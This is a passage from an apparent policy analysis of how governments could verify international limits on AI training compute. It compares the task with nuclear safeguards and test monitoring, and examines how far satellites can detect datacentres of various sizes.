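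Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a hardware limit into three tasks. Governments have to stop the chips they know about from doing forbidden work, bring every new chip under control, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They think known methods could handle the first two tasks, although some of the technology is unfinished. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limits get lower.

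A hardware limit also removes some of the vagueness that Abecassis criticised in MAIM. Two governments may never agree on when AI research has become fully automated, but they can specify a number of chips. The limit works as a red line only if a rival cannot build superintelligence without exceeding it. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be enough if governments adopted it now, but warn that new methods could weaken it.

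### The draft agreement in numbers

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need the coalition's approval and have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither.

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If it achieved half that speed in practice, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. Sixteen would take about four years, though they would reach the lower limit of 10^22 in about two weeks.

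Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university departments as well as the largest AI companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the monitoring.

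Developers can improve a model after its main training run, so the draft includes a separate ban on further training above 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a fixed limit would gradually become ineffective, so they would also prohibit research that advances general AI models or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

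This part of the plan brings back some of the difficulty that the hardware line was meant to avoid, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell whether a mathematician has had a new idea. Scher and colleagues hope to find indirect evidence, for instance by checking that developers use only approved methods in the medium-sized runs that the agreement allows.

If a country broke the agreement, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. This last step resembles the sabotage threatened under MAIM, but the coalition would be responding to a breach of a written limit, whereas a state practising MAIM would have to decide for itself that a rival's AI had become too dangerous.

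### Looser limits and what they cost

Other proposals allow much larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit cluster speed, measured in operations per second. The chip numbers in brackets below are approximate conversions that assume 10^15 operations per second for each H100.

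| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 a second (100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18 a second (1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (100,000) |

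A ban at 10^27 would allow a thousand times as much computation as one at 10^24. A developer could run 100,000 H100s for more than seven months before breaking the looser ban.

Governments have used similar thresholds to regulate models without banning them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and that the Biden administration required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. The same review mentions an earlier treaty proposal in which Miotti and Akash Wasil set the threshold at 10^21, far below any training limit in the table.

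Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so all these figures are judgements about risk. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because they think one that is too high could be catastrophic. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1 and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The draft would bar developers from training either model from scratch, but people could keep using existing models.

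A hospital, for example, could keep its current chatbot but might wait decades for a better general one. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that their plan would still mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

A limit of 10^27 would leave more room for civilian AI, but a rival could get closer to superintelligence without exceeding it. Governments would probably have to tighten this limit too. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years.

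Even the strict version leaves a large risk that a government could abandon the agreement and quickly start a forbidden training run, because Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They would leave the chips in place so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

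### What a state could check without permission

A declaring state could adopt any of these numbers without a treaty, but it could not check all of them from outside. The total number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, for how long, and for what, and satellite images show little about the last two.

The speed of a cluster is easier to estimate, because it depends on the hardware in the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. A state acting alone might therefore be able to police the limits on cluster speed that Miotti and Aguirre propose. It could not police a limit of 16 chips, because 16 chips fit in two servers. The strictest limits give the most protection against a superintelligence bid, but they also depend most on the rival's cooperation.

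### What inspectors would also learn

Inspections thorough enough to reassure one government may reveal more than the other is willing to share. Suppose China admitted American inspectors to every site with more than 16 H100s. To confirm that engineers were using only approved training methods, the inspectors would have to learn something about those methods. While confirming that a cluster was only running existing models, they might also learn who was using it, possibly including members of the Chinese armed forces. American companies would have the same worries about Chinese inspectors.

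A register of chips would also show a rival what to attack. Scher and colleagues want to move chips into a limited number of monitored facilities, which would make them easier to bomb as well as to inspect. This is a particular problem for a government whose rival has threatened to sabotage its datacentres. The government may refuse to declare a site because it fears an attack, and the rival may take the refusal as evidence of a superintelligence bid.

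Inspections could also expose weakness. Arnold thought China might pretend to be further behind than it was to avoid sabotage. Inspectors could uncover such a pretence, but they might also find that a country really was far behind. Its rival could then abandon the agreement, believing it would win a race.

Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. They argue that the risk is worth taking because a race to superintelligence would be much more dangerous, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. This argument is unlikely to persuade a government that thinks the danger is remote or expects to win the race.

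Better technology could reduce how much inspectors need to see. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained, sensors that measure power use and network traffic outside the chips, and firmware that lets a chip work only with a valid licence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study led by Ben Harack at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes all three measures, along with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Harack and colleagues set no compute limit of their own.

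Scher and colleagues say that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, so they want to start with on-site inspectors. The two governments would therefore have to reveal the most at the beginning, when they had the least reason to trust each other.

Under the draft, if inspectors could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to power them down, and inspectors would only need to check that they stayed off. A government could use this rule to keep a sensitive method private. It would lose the use of the chips, however, so it would be much less willing to do this with chips that its armed forces needed every day.

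Registering the biggest datacentres also carries less risk of revealing targets, because rivals can already find most of them. A register would reveal much more about small sites. Governments could reduce this risk by starting with a limit that covers only very large clusters, but smaller projects would then escape inspection.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their analysis gives some reason to think that governments could control declared chips if they wanted to. Whether the United States or China would admit the other's inspectors is a political question.

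### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States already restricts hardware exports to China, but it does so to stay ahead. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to Reuters, he also said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, American export records will reveal less about how much compute it has.

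A treaty on hardware would bind both the United States and China, and neither has proposed one. They held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Later that month the White House said the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council published a nearly identical description, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

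Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of the aims he described involved limiting chips or training.

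Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks at the summit on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to Washington's new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the leaders' understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

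The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that round went ahead or what it produced.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the United States and China might agree to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said even notification would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he saw some value in the talks for building confidence. Scher and colleagues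 would also begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, and introduce their full limits in stages.

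## How well nuclear enrichment and testing can be seen

The plans for a hardware limit borrow from nuclear arms control, in which governments count a scarce material and let foreign inspectors check the count. People who doubt that anyone could police AI, such as Stokes, often compare it unfavourably with nuclear monitoring, which can make nuclear monitoring sound easier than it has been. Inspectors were able to report Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and seismometers can detect a modest underground explosion thousands of kilometres away. But governments have taken years to expose secret plants, and they still disagree about whether two suspected explosions were nuclear tests.

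### What enrichment gives away

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3–5% for power stations and about 90% for weapons. Most plants do this by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which raises the share slightly.

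The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, starts by weighing a plant's nuclear material. Inspectors take the amount the plant held at the last count, add deliveries, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what they find. If a plant held 1,000 kg, received 500 kg and shipped 400 kg, it should now hold 1,100 kg. If inspectors find 1,097 kg, somebody may have stolen the other 3 kg, but it may also be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Inspectors rely on cameras and seals between visits.

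The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a government can try to cheat this system, such as borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, replacing missing fuel with dummies, and falsifying records. A government can also remove a little material at a time, hoping each loss will pass for measurement error.

Enrichment also leaves traces that are hard to clean up. Tiny particles of uranium escape from the equipment and settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors swab these surfaces, and a laboratory measures how enriched the particles are. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of parts of a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric until it had refurbished the building. The inspectors still found enriched uranium particles, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

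The swabs were less helpful in showing who had enriched the uranium. Some particles found in Iran were highly enriched, which could have meant Iran was already making material for weapons. By 2005, after comparing them with parts from Pakistan, the IAEA had concluded that most of these particles had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge equipment.

Centrifuges need parts that few factories can make, such as rotors (the thin tubes that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of tube). Intelligence services look for orders of these parts and of the special steel and carbon fibre used to make them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA kept count of Iran's centrifuge parts until Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) said it had lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had and would not be able to restore the record.

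### The agency's quantities and deadlines

The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state that already had the workshops and had practised the process would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gave a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity. The table combines these figures.

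| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

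The detection goals only loosely match the conversion times. A state that stole uranium metal the day after an inspection might finish making bomb parts before the inspectors returned, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The agency allowed longer gaps between inspections in countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. It now plans inspections country by country but still sets timeliness goals. The IAEA (2026) warned that the longer it went without checking Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could not give assurance that none had been diverted.

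When the IAEA sampled declared material, it also aimed for a set chance of detecting a loss, 90% where it wanted high assurance and 20% where it would accept low assurance. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. These percentages apply only to the accounting, and there is no comparable figure for the chance of finding a plant that a government has never declared.

Even the accounting takes a lot of work. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility.

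### A breakout calculation

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a state would need to turn the uranium it already has into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Outsiders can estimate it from published stockpile figures. Just before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, in hexafluoride form, according to ThePrint.

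If all of Iran's uranium stock was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This fits the IAEA's statement that the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Engineers measure the further enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much material goes into the centrifuges, how much comes out and how enriched each part is:

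SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the weights in kilograms of the product, the waste and the feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. A plant has to make 27.8 kg of 90% enriched product to get 25 kg of uranium-235. If the waste still contains 20% uranium-235, the plant needs 48.6 kg of the 60% uranium as feed and leaves 20.8 kg of waste. The separative work is 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU.

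Making the material for a bomb from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, would take about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). A state with 60% uranium has already done almost 99% of that work. A fairly small plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year would need more than five years to make the material from natural uranium, but only 23 days from Iran's stock of 60% uranium. Adding the IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for conversion into metal gives 30 to 44 days in total, not much longer than the one-month detection goal.

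Iran was also adding to the stock. Fortune (2025) reported the previous IAEA figure, 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025, so Iran had added about 32 kg in 27 days. At that rate it would have produced another significant quantity every five weeks.

Breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, depends on the plant's capacity and how much uranium-235 the operators are willing to leave in the waste. It doesn't account for transport, assembly or the possibility that the bomb would not work, and it doesn't show whether a government has decided to build one. But analysts who disagreed about Iran's intentions could still agree on the calculation if inspectors had recently measured the uranium stock.

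### After the inspectors left Iran

Nobody has measured Iran's enriched uranium since the attacks on its nuclear sites. PBS News reported that by February 2026 the IAEA could not say how much Iran had, what form it was in or where it was. In June the agency called a check "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported for Reuters that on 19 November the United States and three European governments were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

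The most awkward gap in monitoring is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began first. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels where Iran keeps some of its 60% uranium. Satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels, but the photographs do not show whether the plant is inside or whether the vehicles were carrying anything.

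Iran says its programme is peaceful, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that being unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also ended the inspections through which other governments learned how much it had. The breakout calculation now uses a stock figure that is well over a year old.

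### Plants that governments found late

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed that Iran was secretly building a nuclear facility at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Construction had been under way for at least a year, and inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iran later admitted that it had started work on centrifuges in 1985, about 17 years before the group's announcement. Iran argued that it had broken no rule at Natanz, because its arrangements with the IAEA at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

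Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, followed a similar course. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that they had already known. Western intelligence services had watched the site for several years. Iran said it had begun the work in 2007, which by its own account made the declaration at least two years late, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Without the intelligence services, governments might have had only Iran's word for when the work began.

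According to American officials, Syria began building a reactor near al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in 2001. The builders hid the reactor's shape behind extra walls and a false roof. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but did not know what it was until 2007, when they received photographs taken inside. Israel destroyed it on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly finished.

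Even with those photographs, the CIA told George W. Bush that it had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts had not found a plant for extracting plutonium or a workshop for making bombs. Bush declined to attack. After the Israeli raid, Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors found uranium particles there in June 2008, but the IAEA did not conclude that the site had very likely been a reactor until May 2011, ten years after construction began.

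North Korea's enrichment hall was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world. The United States had accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme in 2002 but had never been able to show where it was. In November 2010 North Korean officials took the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker into the hall, which they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. They told him that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. The hall was in an existing building that had made reactor fuel, so analysts had no large new complex to find. Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running.

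Plutonium production is usually harder to hide, because a reactor is large and gives off heat. Centrifuges need less space and electricity, and a small plant can look like any other industrial building. Satellites had photographed all four of these sites before their governments acknowledged them, but analysts had no source who had been inside.

### What a nuclear test gives away

A nuclear explosion is much harder than enrichment to pass off as something else. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization had certified 307 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities by February 2026 (CTBTO 2026).

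Most underground tests show up first on seismometers. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore send out strong pressure waves and comparatively weak sideways ones. Analysts work out where and when the event happened by comparing the times at which the first waves reach different stations. They use underwater microphones in a similar way for explosions at sea, and other instruments record very low-frequency sound travelling through the air.

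None of this proves that an explosion was nuclear, since a mine or an army can set off a large chemical charge. The network's fourth technology provides the proof by collecting radioactive dust and gases such as xenon from the air. Analysts then use weather records to estimate where the gas came from. An underground test may leak gas late or not at all. After North Korea's test in February 2013, the network did not detect xenon for about eight weeks.

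According to the CTBTO (2026), its monitoring network can detect test explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. This is far better than seismologists could do during the 1963 test-ban talks.

The location of an underground test usually settles attribution as well. At sea or high in the atmosphere, it may not point to anyone.

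### Two explosions in dispute

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the southern oceans. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere typically produce this pattern, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then lets its light through again. The suspected yield was two or three kilotons. American aircraft looked for radioactive debris and found none.

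A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Parts of the American intelligence community disagreed. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, possibly working together, but neither has admitted to a test. Today's monitoring network would probably detect an explosion of that size, even at sea, but its data might still not show who was responsible.

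The more recent dispute concerns a much smaller event. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, said that the test took place at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

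The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first replied that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in western China. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, so he could not say with confidence what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, since an event too weak to identify could have almost any cause, but a government could easily quote only the one that suited it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published remarks by China's ambassador in Vienna, who rejected the accusation and cited Floyd's first statement.

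The American explanation for the weak signal is "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavern so that less of its energy passes into the rock. DiNanno said that China had used this method, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). In 1966 the United States showed that decoupling can work by exploding a device with a yield of 380 tonnes in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock.

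For hard rock in stable regions, seismologists relate magnitude to yield with the formula magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10 of the yield in kilotons. By this formula, the 2020 event's magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to roughly five tonnes of TNT. If decoupling had weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the real yield would have been nearly 400 tonnes. The signal could therefore have come from a small industrial blast, a minor earthquake or a well-hidden nuclear test. These estimates are rough because the formula is less reliable for events this small. Building a cavern for a blast of several hundred tonnes would also be a large job.

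In 2020 the State Department expressed concern about extensive digging at Lop Nur, China's test site, and said China had often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Both would help a government hide a test, but neither shows that one took place. PISM noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American claim.

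The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. According to VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, the CTBTO cannot take the American claim any further without inspections, and checking it gets harder with time. Xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal a test, loses half its radioactivity in about five days, and Washington made its accusation more than five years after the event.

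An inspection might also have been difficult to organise at the time. The CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 km apart, and the treaty does not allow an inspection area to extend more than 50 km in any direction. Location estimates for such weak signals may be well off, so the events could have been closer together, but inspectors would first have had to decide where to look.

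### Why states let nuclear inspectors in

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that governments were able to agree on nuclear inspections even though nuclear weapons work is not easy to recognise. They examined 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods to give 29 cases. For each case, they assessed how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use and how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy.

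Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military production of nuclear material as hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a weapons programme can follow the civilian path until a late stage. They quote an American official who wrote in 1967, decades before Fordow and al-Kibar, that governments could often find nuclear facilities by their own means but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspection.

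Another reason governments accepted inspections was that nuclear technology had few uses beyond electricity and bombs. An inspector inside an enrichment plant would learn little about the host's tanks or car industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to other military secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

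Arms control requires less intrusive inspection when weapons are easy to distinguish from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. The United States could now tell the two apart by satellite, so it dropped its demand for inspections and signed agreements limiting missiles.

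Large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to hide from satellites, according to Morić and Korda's *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025). They note that the United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified, until 1986 without on-site inspections. But the two governments helped each other by not concealing their weapons from satellites.

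Vaynman and Volpe call the worst case in this scheme the "dead zone", where a technology is in use everywhere and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Satellites moved into it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by then both the armed forces and commercial companies depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that verifying a comprehensive ban was impossible, and that inspections could reveal too much about other military systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to run into the same two problems.

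The study's evidence supports the general pattern better than a prediction about any one technology. Only five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biological weapons, did produce a treaty, though one with no means of verification. The researchers classed each technology by their own judgment, and they set aside political causes such as the end of détente to isolate the effect of technology. The theory also concerns whether governments can agree on inspections, not how long they will tolerate them. Nuclear technology in Iran is as narrow as it was when Iran accepted inspectors, but since June 2025 the IAEA has had almost no access beyond the Bushehr power station.

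## Whether the hardware can be hidden or scattered

A very big datacentre is hard to hide for the same reasons as a nuclear reactor, while a small one is easier to hide, like a centrifuge hall. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attempt at superintelligence to need a very big one. A rival could still avoid detection by hiding a large site or by dividing the work among sites too small to notice.

### What analysts can see from above

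The machinery that carries heat away from the chips usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the non-profit research institute uses this to map AI datacentres. Its researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel generators for power cuts, and a substation that links the site to the grid. They look for all three together because a warehouse or factory might have any one of them. In China a building often covers the substation, but cables still run out of it.

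Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its fans. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google datacentre in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too high for the building, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI thinks its figures for computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Amazon's standard datacentres can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

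Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW datacentre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A photograph from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

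Khazna wanted to seem ahead of schedule, while a government hiding a superintelligence project would want to seem to be building nothing, or something else. The Ajman photographs are good evidence that analysts can check a builder's claims once they know where to look, but they don't show that analysts could have found the site without being told where it was.

The study's other site is Colossus, which xAI set up in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The building could pass for any large factory, but the analyst identified it by the cooling towers, chillers, generators and three substations around it. The analyst estimated a supply of about 150 MW from the size of the newest substation, which was close to the figure the local utility had announced. Photographs taken from an aeroplane had earlier shown 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had permits for 15. xAI then began to remove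 the extra turbines.

A disguise therefore has to cover the power and cooling plant as well as the chips. But according to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding datacentres from scratch, because the buildings can look ordinary. Epoch AI's searches usually begin with a news report, a company announcement or another site nearby. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon datacentre in Indiana. Without the news report, they would have had about 3,000 American counties to search.

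### How much researchers have found

Press accounts have confused how much of the world's AI compute this work covers. When it launched in November 2025, Epoch AI's map included 13 of the largest AI datacentres in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying then that "this subset", meaning the sites on the map, "is an estimated 15% of AI compute" delivered by chipmakers worldwide. TechSpot reversed the meaning and reported that a "hidden subset" made up roughly 15%, so its readers would have concluded that researchers had found the other 85%.

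Epoch AI has since extended the map. It estimated that the sites covered 45% of global AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the total number of chips is uncertain. The remaining compute is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out datacentres that opened before 2024 and has only recently begun to look seriously outside the United States.

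Epoch AI's map covers China much less thoroughly. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. In the United States, researchers can read planning permits, tax agreements and air-quality applications, which sometimes include blueprints. An intelligence agency has better satellite images than Epoch AI and can intercept messages, so governments know at least as much as the map shows.

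### Where a datacentre disappears among other buildings

The best public evidence on how small a site satellites can find comes from Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who built a program to recognise datacentres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

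Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives their findings below that size. The row for 100,000 uses a power estimate from Teague and colleagues' study of underwater datacentres. That estimate also includes the network and the other equipment in the servers.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What stands outside | If nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
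| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | Extensive cooling plant and a large power supply | Analysts should find it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants | Analysts can find most sites |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder to find |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive to look for |

Cooling towers explain much of the change at 10 MW, because they are worth installing only above 5 to 10 MW. The hardware for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and buildings of that size rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A small building with a row of tall towers is therefore odd enough to notice. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers,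 and the hardware for 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one analysis. Clymer's sample had few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. A search of a whole country would also raise many false alarms. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and a program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to examine 1,000 ordinary sites along with any that hid AI hardware.

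The limit also depends on heat rather than computing capacity, so a site that satellites can only just pick out will hold more compute with each generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of who owns AI chips, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about 1,472 watts for each H100 it ran in 2024, including the supporting equipment. At that rate, 10 MW supplies about 6,800 H100s. In November 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, another xAI site in Memphis and the largest in the world by compute, at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW. At Colossus 2's rate, 10 MW supplies nearly 11,800 H100-equivalents.

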